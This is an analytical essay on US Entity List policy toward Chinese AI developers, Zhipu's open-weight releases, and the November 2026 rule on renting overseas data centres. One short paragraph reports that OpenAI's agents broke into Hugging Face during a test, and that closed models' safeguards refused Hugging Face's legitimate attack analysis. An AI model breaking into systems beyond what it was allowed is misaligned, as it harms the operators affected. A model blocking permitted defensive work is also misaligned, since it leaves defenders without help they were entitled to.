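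The pause lasted another five months. On 12 November lawmakers were still demanding that Commerce list DeepSeek and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. The seven listings of 23 November included neither company, so DeepSeek was still unlisted in late November, as it had been in June.

The committee's vote makes the threat of a listing almost useless for influencing DeepSeek's releases. The committee has already decided that the company belongs on the list. The listing now depends on how Commerce judges relations with China, and another open-weight release would hardly affect that judgement. DeepSeek is more likely to be listed if relations get worse, and its own conduct matters little.

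The episode also shows that a majority on the committee is not enough in practice to list a company. After the Megaspeed scandal broke in November, Bessent said that several departments had agreed for months that Commerce should list the company, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall, *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026). Bessent, who had raised the possibility of Entity List designations in July, could help to approve a listing of Moonshot but couldn't publish it. His department runs financial sanctions, which he also threatened, but these are a separate penalty from compute denial.

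Even the president's approval may not be enough to start a crackdown. In early November Donald Trump authorized action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, for the third time in 2026, according to an Axios report summarized in The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. Axios' unnamed sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly held it up. Those sources may have had their own reasons to blame him, but the long gap in listings is a matter of public record.

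### What a listing could cost the United States

Reuters' sources said the pause came about because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need, and it has shown that it will restrict that supply.

The harshest recent response followed the Affiliates Rule, which would have applied to an estimated 20,000 companies in China, according to Koren and Spicher. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Busan in October 2025, Commerce suspended the rule and paused other export-control actions affecting China.

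A smaller American step drew a smaller Chinese response in June 2026. On 8 June the Pentagon added companies including Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts defence contracts. Two Chinese ministries retaliated on 22 June with measures against 56 US entities. The commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American companies, and the finance ministry barred Chinese government bodies from buying products made by another 46. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson saying the export ban was a response to the Pentagon's list.

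The ten companies include drone makers and two rare earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also prohibits sellers outside China from passing Chinese-made dual-use goods to the ten. Still, Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the response as restrained. Most of the targets were defence companies that already did little business with China, and Beijing did not target American consumer technology or biotechnology firms.

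Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would probably draw a stronger response than the Pentagon's list did and a weaker one than the Affiliates Rule did. A listing would cut off goods, so it would hurt one prominent company more than the Pentagon's list does, but it would affect far fewer companies than the Affiliates Rule. Commerce has acted as though it feared a response close to the one the Affiliates Rule drew.

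At the September 2026 summit in Washington, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Trade concerns could still limit new listings, because refusing to bargain away existing rules doesn't imply a willingness to add names. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thinks Beijing has grown used to the existing controls as its own chip industry has improved. Other analysts warned that new restrictions could still provoke retaliation. No Chinese AI developer joined the list in the two months after the summit.

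### American support for open weights

A threat to punish open-weight release would also contradict what the administration says about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights. When Bessent threatened Moonshot a year later, he wrote that "We support open-source AI and the innovation it unlocks" and added that "open source is not open season on American IP". A Chinese developer could fairly conclude that it may publish weights as long as it does not steal American IP.

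American industry made a similar distinction. On 24 July, three days before the K3 weights came out, technology companies published their joint letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The companies accepted that open weights carry real risks but said prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. They also argued that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because those models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing.

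The letter calls for distinguishing distillation, a common training technique, from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and for targeted legal and commercial measures against the latter. Those measures could be used to punish Moonshot if the accusations were true, but the letter offers no support for punishing a developer because it published weights.

The number of signatories doubled from 25 to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Amazon was missing at first but appears on a later version with more than 250 names. Anthropic is not on that version, although it too opposes a general ban on open weights. The signatories include Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips a listing would cut off, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent them out. These companies would have to obey a listing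 but would probably lobby against one that punished a developer for publishing weights.

An incident that same month showed why some American companies want Chinese weights. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which had been on the Entity List for a year and a half. It could run GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

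Uren repeats a claim by an Axios source close to the administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. So far they haven't got one. In its reply to the July threats, China's commerce ministry mentioned nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

### What a developer could conclude about credibility

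Suppose that in July a developer thought it equally likely that Bessent's threat was serious or a bluff. If the threat was serious, the developer expected an 80% chance that BIS would list Moonshot by late November. If it was a bluff, it put the chance at 5%, since BIS might still act for some other reason. Four months without a listing would then reduce its belief that the threat was serious from 50% to about 17%:

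0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The percentages are invented, and a developer that expected BIS to take a year would change its mind much less. But a slow case can still end in a penalty. BIS listed Megaspeed, which US authorities had been investigating since 2024. The calculation also concerns a threat to punish distillation. The government hasn't clearly threatened to punish release, so the record can't show whether such a threat would work.

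The conditions behind the pause could also change quickly. In November Commerce listed Megaspeed less than two weeks after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with one of its former executives, which suggests that a domestic scandal can outweigh fear of Beijing's reaction. The trade truce with China runs only until January 2027, when Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has criticized Commerce for leaving loopholes in the controls, will take over the Senate Banking Committee. The past year's restraint is therefore only a limited guide for a developer planning a spring release.

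The K3 release would have been hard to deter with any threat, because Moonshot had promised the weights by a fixed date and backing down five days after Kratsios's post could have looked like an admission of guilt. Moonshot was short of computing power at the time. Nusca reports that it had paused new subscriptions because demand threatened to overwhelm its servers. It therefore had reason to value future chips, but it published anyway. It may have doubted that a listing would come, expected one regardless of what it did, or thought it could replace what it lost.

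### Releases that developers quietly dropped

Moonshot had announced a release date, so people would have noticed if it had cancelled. A developer that had announced nothing could train a model, decide that publishing it was too risky and sell access instead, and outsiders would not know that it had considered an open release. If a threat stopped three of ten developers that had planned to publish, the public would see seven releases and might conclude that the threat had deterred no one.

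Deterred developers also have little reason to explain themselves. A Chinese company could embarrass itself at home by admitting that it gave in to Washington, and it could easily cite commercial reasons instead. Alibaba had already kept one of its strongest models closed so that it could sell access, without any threat from the United States. Delays are just as hard to interpret, since a developer might postpone a release because of a threat or because the model isn't ready.

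Chinese policy makes it even harder to tell why a developer withholds its weights. In July Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from the country's top AI developers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Uren expects the Chinese government to lose patience with open releases as the models become more dangerous. If a Chinese developer stops publishing its best weights in 2027, it may be obeying its own government. Researchers could not tell from a list of published models whether fear of losing American chips had played any part, but they could learn this from internal documents or interviews with former staff.

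## What listed developers did afterwards

BIS has put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, and most of them kept publishing weights. The clearest case is Zhipu, which has released much larger open-weight models since its listing in January 2025 than it had before.

When BIS listed these developers, it cited military modernization, surveillance in Xinjiang or, for the telecoms company Huawei, alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. It listed none of them for releasing weights. Their later behaviour can show whether a listing stops releases and roughly how much it harms the developer, but not whether a threat tied to release would work. In the deterrence model, a developer already on the list has p1 and p0 both equal to 1, so another release adds nothing to its expected loss, and it will publish whenever it gains anything by doing so. A listing could still prevent releases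 by leaving the developer with too little compute to train a model worth publishing.

### Zhipu's models before and after its listing

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By the time BIS listed it, its 50 or more open models had over 30 million downloads, according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* (Zhang, 2025). Most of those models were small, and Zhipu kept its best models of 2023 and 2024 closed.

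The table shows its main language models. The MIT licence is a short standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use.

| Date | Model | Weights (billions) | Licence | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GLM-130B | 130 | Research use only | Yes |
| 2023 | ChatGLM, large version | About 100 | None | No |
| 2024 | GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus | Undisclosed | None | No |
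| **January 2025** | **BIS lists Zhipu** | | | |
| April 2025 | GLM-4-32B | 32 | MIT | Yes |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 | MIT | Yes |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | About 355 | MIT | Yes |
| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | About 355 | MIT | Yes |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 | MIT | Yes |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 754 | MIT | Yes |
| By July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 744 | MIT | Yes |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 744 | Zhipu's own | Yes, after a delay |
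| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | MIT | Yes |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | About 750 | Not announced | Promised, with no date |

For a year and a half after the listing, Zhipu was more open than before. Its models also got bigger. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 23 trillion tokens of text, while GLM-5 uses 40 billion and was trained on 28.5 trillion. Using the rule of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-4.5 and 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5. Ten thousand H200s could have done the larger run in about 20 days. These estimates leave out experiments and the later stages of training, but they show that a listed developer could increase the computation in its main training run by more than half in about six months.

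The models were also good enough to attract attention abroad. The press release *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI* (2026) described GLM-5 as close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at practical programming. Zhipu then claimed that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). Those are the company's own claims, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems, which suggests that the models were useful for demanding work.

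Zhipu's models stopped growing in size after February 2026. GLM-5.3 improves on GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model, and GLM-5.4 builds on GLM-5. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) explains that GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, which adds depth without adding weights. Zhipu says this makes it as capable as a model with two to three trillion weights. A developer short of chips for training might well choose such a design, though it would also appeal to one that wanted lower costs. Running layers twice does take extra computing each time someone uses the model.

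### Did the listing hurt Zhipu?

Zhipu responded to the listing on 15 January 2025, the day before it took effect. In a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full, the company said the listing "will not materially affect our business" because it had all the core technology for large models. Zhipu had customers and investors to reassure, and the reason it gave for this prediction was about model design and didn't mention chips.

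The first accounts after the listing support the prediction, at least for sales. In the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, Zhipu AI reported revenue of 190.9 million yuan for the first half of 2025, more than four times the 44.9 million of a year earlier. It also presented its open-source strategy to investors as a strength and reported more than 45 million downloads of its open models.

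Zhipu's research spending rose too, from 2.195 billion yuan in all of 2024 to 1.595 billion in just the first half of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025). Computing services made up about 1.15 billion yuan, or roughly 72%, of the half-year total. So the listing did not stop Zhipu from buying a great deal of computing, but the spending figures don't show how much it got, because higher prices per chip-hour would also raise spending.

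Two features of Zhipu's business probably reduced the effect of its listing. Zhipu rents much of its computing from other companies, which a listing does little to prevent, and names its dependence on them as a business risk. It also earned about 85% of its revenue in early 2025 from models installed on customers' own machines. Those customers supply the chips, and unlisted ones can buy whatever the country-wide controls allow.

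In July 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that the company had enough computing power for now and did not need to buy more chips (Ta Nea, *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek*, 2025). He was introducing GLM-4.5, which runs on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips. As a listed company, Zhipu had little prospect of a licence for H20s, so he had good reason to say it didn't need them.

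By January 2026, Zhipu was limiting new sales of its coding subscription because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. This shortage is hard to blame on the listing, since Moonshot, which is not on the list, had to pause new subscriptions for the same reason in July 2026. Rapid growth in demand and the country-wide chip controls are enough to explain both shortages.

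The listing did not stop investors from funding Zhipu either. The company raised about $557 million by going public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and set aside about 70% of the net proceeds for research and development. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* gives its market value as $52.83 billion. In June the company announced that it planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026), which uses Zhipu's stock-market name.

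I think Zhipu's prediction was roughly right for 2025, mostly because country-wide controls had already barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips. If Zhipu hadn't been listed, it might have bought some H20s that year and perhaps some H200s in 2026, when only tens of thousands reached Chinese developers in total. Being listed would have hurt Zhipu much more if Washington had let unlisted Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips freely.

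The listing was also the milder kind, because the Federal Register entries lack the extra footnote on foreign-made goods that Geopolitechs reported.

### Unlisted developers over the same months

A before-and-after comparison for Zhipu is misleading because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four days after the listing took effect. R1 changed how the whole Chinese industry thought about open weights, and Zhipu's product director has said it changed his company's thinking too. Most of the increase in openness after January 2025 was therefore probably a response to DeepSeek, and Zhipu might have opened up just as much without the listing.

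In July 2025, within weeks of GLM-4.5, the unlisted developers Moonshot and Alibaba published Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. According to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, Zhipu charged 11 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, compared with 15 cents and $2.50 for Kimi K2. A company severely short of chips would be unlikely to start a price war, since low prices attract more users and serving them takes chips.

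Zhipu, the listed company, wasn't behind in training compute either. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active weights, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhipu's model took about 50% more.

The gap had reversed by mid-2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights while Zhipu was still working with about 750 billion. The listing does not necessarily explain the reversal. Moonshot relied heavily on renting computing power overseas, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and a listing by itself does not prohibit such rental. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion weights, in November 2026, but it is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese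 AI model development* attributes the delay to better defences against distillation and to the November data-centre rule, both of which also affect Moonshot.

Whether a developer is listed is also a poor guide to its licences. Moonshot, which is unlisted, published Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name, when Zhipu was using the plain MIT licence. Alibaba, also unlisted, had by then begun to keep some of its strongest models closed. Four companies are far too few for a statistical test, but if being listed strongly affected openness in either direction, Zhipu should differ clearly from the other three. Until August 2026 it was, if anything, slightly more open.

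### Why Zhipu grew more cautious in 2026

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without its weights, which it promised to publish two weeks later after more safety evaluation (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). It published them as promised but replaced the MIT licence with its own. In November it launched GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers and said only that the weights would follow once it finished its safety work.

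The new licence for GLM-5.3 restricts very few users. Companies must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use if they offer the model as a service to others and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Zhipu decides what the review involves. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, products with the model built into specific features are exempt, and for anyone smaller than a giant cloud company the licence works much like the MIT licence.

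The listing is a weak explanation for these changes, because they came 19 months after it and Zhipu's position on the list did not change in the summer of 2026. Three other explanations fit the timing better.

One explanation for the delay is the danger of the model itself. Working with Chinese security teams, Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Someone with the weights could look for similar flaws to exploit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to this risk and contrasts Zhipu's temporary precautions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. Zhipu had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months before the listing.

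On 26 August, while the GLM-5.3 weights were still on hold, Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under a plain MIT licence, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. The release fits the safety explanation especially well, since a company turning against open weights in general would be unlikely to do that, but it also fits a company that gives away its smaller models to advertise the larger ones.

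Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* prefers that commercial explanation. It argues that Zhipu is now well enough known to charge for access, and that safety is the official reason. Zhipu needs the money because it lost about $325 million in the first half of 2025, more than ten times its revenue, and its public shareholders expect that to change. The broker KGI's July 2026 overview, *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)*, is subtitled "China's Emerging Anthropic?", and Anthropic makes its money from closed models. Zhipu had already raised prices when it released GLM-5.1 in April.

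Xataka also gives an example of how open weights can reduce a developer's revenue. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, so it doesn't need Zhipu's computers and may pay Zhipu nothing. Keeping GLM-5.4 closed for even a few months gives customers like this a reason to subscribe. The $10 billion threshold for GLM-5.3 has a commercial use too, because it lets Zhipu hold back the cloud companies that could most easily take its customers.

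The third possible cause is pressure from Beijing. Officials from the commerce ministry began meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu around June 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The state planning agency also attended. Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups.

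The talks were part of a wider effort to keep Chinese AI technology in the country. In April the planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in May Beijing tightened its scrutiny of overseas deals involving Chinese technology, as Mint reports in *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

Two of Reuters' sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Later releases by Chinese developers suggest that no general ban was in force by the autumn. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and an update, K3.1 Pro, by early November, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in between. The GLM-5.3 licence also does not seem designed to keep technology from foreigners, since it would restrict Alibaba or Tencent as readily as Microsoft, while any small American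 company could use the weights freely.

Zhipu's motives for withholding GLM-5.4 are harder to judge, because an open-ended safety review would also be a convenient way to wait for Beijing's decision without saying so. Xataka reports that Chinese researchers have proposed making this kind of safety work standard for every open model, which would make it harder to tell the company's caution from the government's. Safety and revenue seem to me the most likely reasons for withholding weights, though waiting for Beijing is a real possibility for GLM-5.4. If Zhipu publishes the weights within a few months, the revenue and Beijing explanations will both look weaker.

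### Other listed developers

BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to the Entity List in March 2025 over support for China's military modernization. The academy protested and kept publishing. It released the weights of RoboBrain 2.0, a model for controlling robots, and the image model OmniGen2 in June 2025, then Emu3.5, which works with text, images and video, that October. All three are far smaller than frontier language models, so the academy needs fewer chips. Because it depends on research funding and reputation, it would also gain little by keeping its models closed.

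Inspur mainly makes servers. When BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023, it left out Inspur Electronic Information, the subsidiary that builds most of the servers. The subsidiary could therefore continue to buy American chips within the country-wide limits. The subsidiary's revenue fell by about 5% in 2023, to 65.9 billion yuan, and then rose by 74% in 2024, to 114.8 billion.

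BIS closed part of the gap two years later, when it listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, including Inspur Electronic Information. That subsidiary still reported revenue of about 80 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, about 90% more than a year earlier. Almost three months of that period came before the new listing, and a server maker can keep selling from stock for a while, so the figure is weak evidence of the longer-term effect.

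Another route stayed open through Aivres, a California server company one-third owned by Inspur. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, which was to rent them to a Shanghai AI developer. BIS can't put an American company on the Entity List, and a one-third stake would fall short of the 50% threshold in the suspended Affiliates Rule.

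Inspur also develops language models, and it became more open with them after the first listing. It had offered its 2021 model, Yuan 1.0, only as a service. In November 2023, eight months after BIS listed its parent company, Inspur Electronic Information published the weights of Yuan 2.0, whose largest version has about 100 billion parameters.

The United States added the speech-technology company iFlytek and the facial-recognition company SenseTime to the list in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Both companies launched their main language models as closed models in 2023. But SenseTime also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the open InternLM models, and iFlytek published the weights of a 13-billion-parameter version of its Spark model in early 2024. Closed flagship models were common among Chinese companies at the time, listed or not.

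BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, and the company kept its largest Pangu language models closed until 30 June 2025, when it published the weights of two, the larger with 72 billion parameters. On the same day Baidu, which has never been listed, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models after years of defending closed models. Pressure from DeepSeek and other open developers can explain why Huawei released its weights on the same day as Baidu, which six years of being listed cannot.

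Huawei is the only company here that a listing clearly hurt. In 2020 BIS extended US export controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business to save Honor from the restrictions. By 2024 revenue was back to 862 billion. The listing hurt Huawei much more than Zhipu because Huawei needed a chip for every phone it sold, whereas Zhipu sells software and rents the computing power it uses. An AI developer would suffer comparable damage only if the penalty also covered the chips it rents.

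### Statistical studies of listed firms

Case histories can't show what a company would have done without a listing. Economists try to estimate this by comparing listed firms, or firms that trade with them, with similar unrestricted firms before and after the listing. They need data from both periods because BIS tends to list successful companies. In a hypothetical example, a group of firms is growing by 40% a year before BIS lists them, and similar unlisted firms are growing by 20%. If the listing cuts the first group's growth to 30% and the second group's stays at 20%, the listed firms still grow faster, so comparing the groups only after the listing would make it look harmless. Comparing the change in each group's growth shows that the listing reduced growth by ten percentage points.

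The best-known study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, used supply-chain data to compare US companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other US companies. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market around the time of the announcement, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell afterwards, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

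These losses help explain why US chip companies lobby against listings, and they give a developer some reason to doubt that Washington will carry out a threat. The study also found that suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under export controls, which matters more for deterrence. If American companies pull back from Chinese customers in general whenever BIS lists one, a developer loses some supplies even if it withholds its weights. In the model, this reduces how much more the developer loses by publishing, just as tighter country-wide controls do.

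The study is much less informative about how a listing affects an AI developer. It covers American suppliers, and its evidence comes mostly from trade in physical goods before Chinese language models became a large business. A fall in Nvidia's share price after a listing doesn't measure how much computing the listed company lost, especially if that company rents its chips.

Research spending and patents are measures that come from the listed firms themselves, but both are hard to interpret. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, slightly more than the year before, even though its revenue had fallen sharply. Some of that money went on replacing parts and software it could no longer buy, so rising research spending can be a sign that a listing is hurting the firm. A count of patents would miss most of what Zhipu has produced since January 2025, because AI developers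 tend to publish their training methods or keep them secret rather than patent them.

A better study would track monthly computing use at listed and unlisted developers of similar size. Few developers disclose those figures. Even with those figures, the study could include only a handful of listed companies that train large language models, and their listings came close to other large shocks, such as the release of R1 and changes to the country-wide chip controls.

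## Early reports after the November 2026 limits on overseas data centres

Zhipu could still rent computing power after BIS listed it, so its experience isn't evidence of what happens to a developer that also loses access to rentals. In November 2026 BIS began restricting overseas rental for every Chinese company. By the end of the month, people familiar with Moonshot and Zhipu had told Reuters that the companies' next flagship models were delayed or likely to be delayed.

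### How overseas rental worked

A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, would buy servers with Nvidia chips and install them in a local data centre. A developer in Beijing would upload its code and training text, train its model on the rented chips and download the finished weights. No chip entered China, and BIS's old advice was that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

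In October 2023 BIS came close to stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, when it began requiring a licence to send such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover chips that stayed in the third country and were used by a Chinese tenant, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent them. In May 2025 BIS warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training Chinese customers' models if those models might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

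Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers sent some of those chips on to China, so the import figures overstate how many were available to rent.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rental supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, of the compute that can train the most advanced models. I would treat these figures with caution, because the same publication had put the overall share at two-fifths earlier that month, before a new model of China's compute halved it.

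Some developers depended on rental much more than others. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot rely on it heavily, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Even developers using that mixture have needed Nvidia chips for the early, most intensive stage of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

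### What the new rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means it is in force while BIS collects comments, until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of how divided the government was over whether to have the rule at all.

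Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. A seller also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that this is the case, and BIS will presume that the seller knows if the data centre won't give enough information about its customers. The same rule applies to customers from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

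A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. This covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer without BIS having to list it by name, which avoids the gap left by the suspended Affiliates Rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also applies when another company uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers, so renting through a middleman doesn't avoid it.

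BIS adds up everything that Chinese customers receive from one data centre or from several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese companies would be under the threshold separately but well over it if they were linked.

The rule also covers chips exported long ago. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer and the operator needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies but not anyone training a language model.

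Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". At first they didn't know how to apply. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that the lack of guidance was causing "sheer chaos in the region", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. In guidance published on 1 December, BIS gave the February date and promised to review applications case by case, according to VOA. ChinaTalk notes that the rule itself lists no factors for deciding them.

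A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals involving only preapproved companies. The five-country provision mainly targets smuggling, but it also makes it harder to build data centres for Chinese developers to rent.

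Neither provision covers data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. Under the rule's current wording, a Chinese developer that lost its cluster in Malaysia could rent one in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

### How much computing stays under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200, so the threshold works out at

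12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reuters rounds this to 750. A data centre with newer chips needs fewer of them to reach the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300s would exceed it.

At 40% of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 H100s running for 90 days would perform

750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research institute Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the US developer xAI released in July 2025, is about 200 times higher. The table uses this estimate and the earlier ones for three smaller Chinese runs to show how long 750 H100s would need for each run.

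| Model | Operations in the main training run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | About 6 months |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | About 9 months |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 50 years |

Under the threshold, developers therefore need a licence to train a model at the scale of Grok 4 overseas, but a patient developer could still train something like Kimi K2 without one. Kimi K2 was close to the best open-weight models in July 2025 and is far behind the best ones now.

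A developer could also rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres, as long as the other Chinese customers there took very few chips. It could use them for experiments or for serving users, but would struggle to use them for a single large training run. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connecting the data centres to allow this would probably make them "linked".

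### Does BIS have the authority?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times that Commerce considered controlling remote computing as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers decided it didn't have the power (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). When reports of the new rule first appeared in August 2026, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that Commerce couldn't enforce a regulation on remote access (Tom's Hardware, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*).

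BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to control remote access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale points out that BIS has acted without the legal change it had asked for. Anyone challenging the rule in court would probably cite Lawler's statement and BIS's support for his bill.

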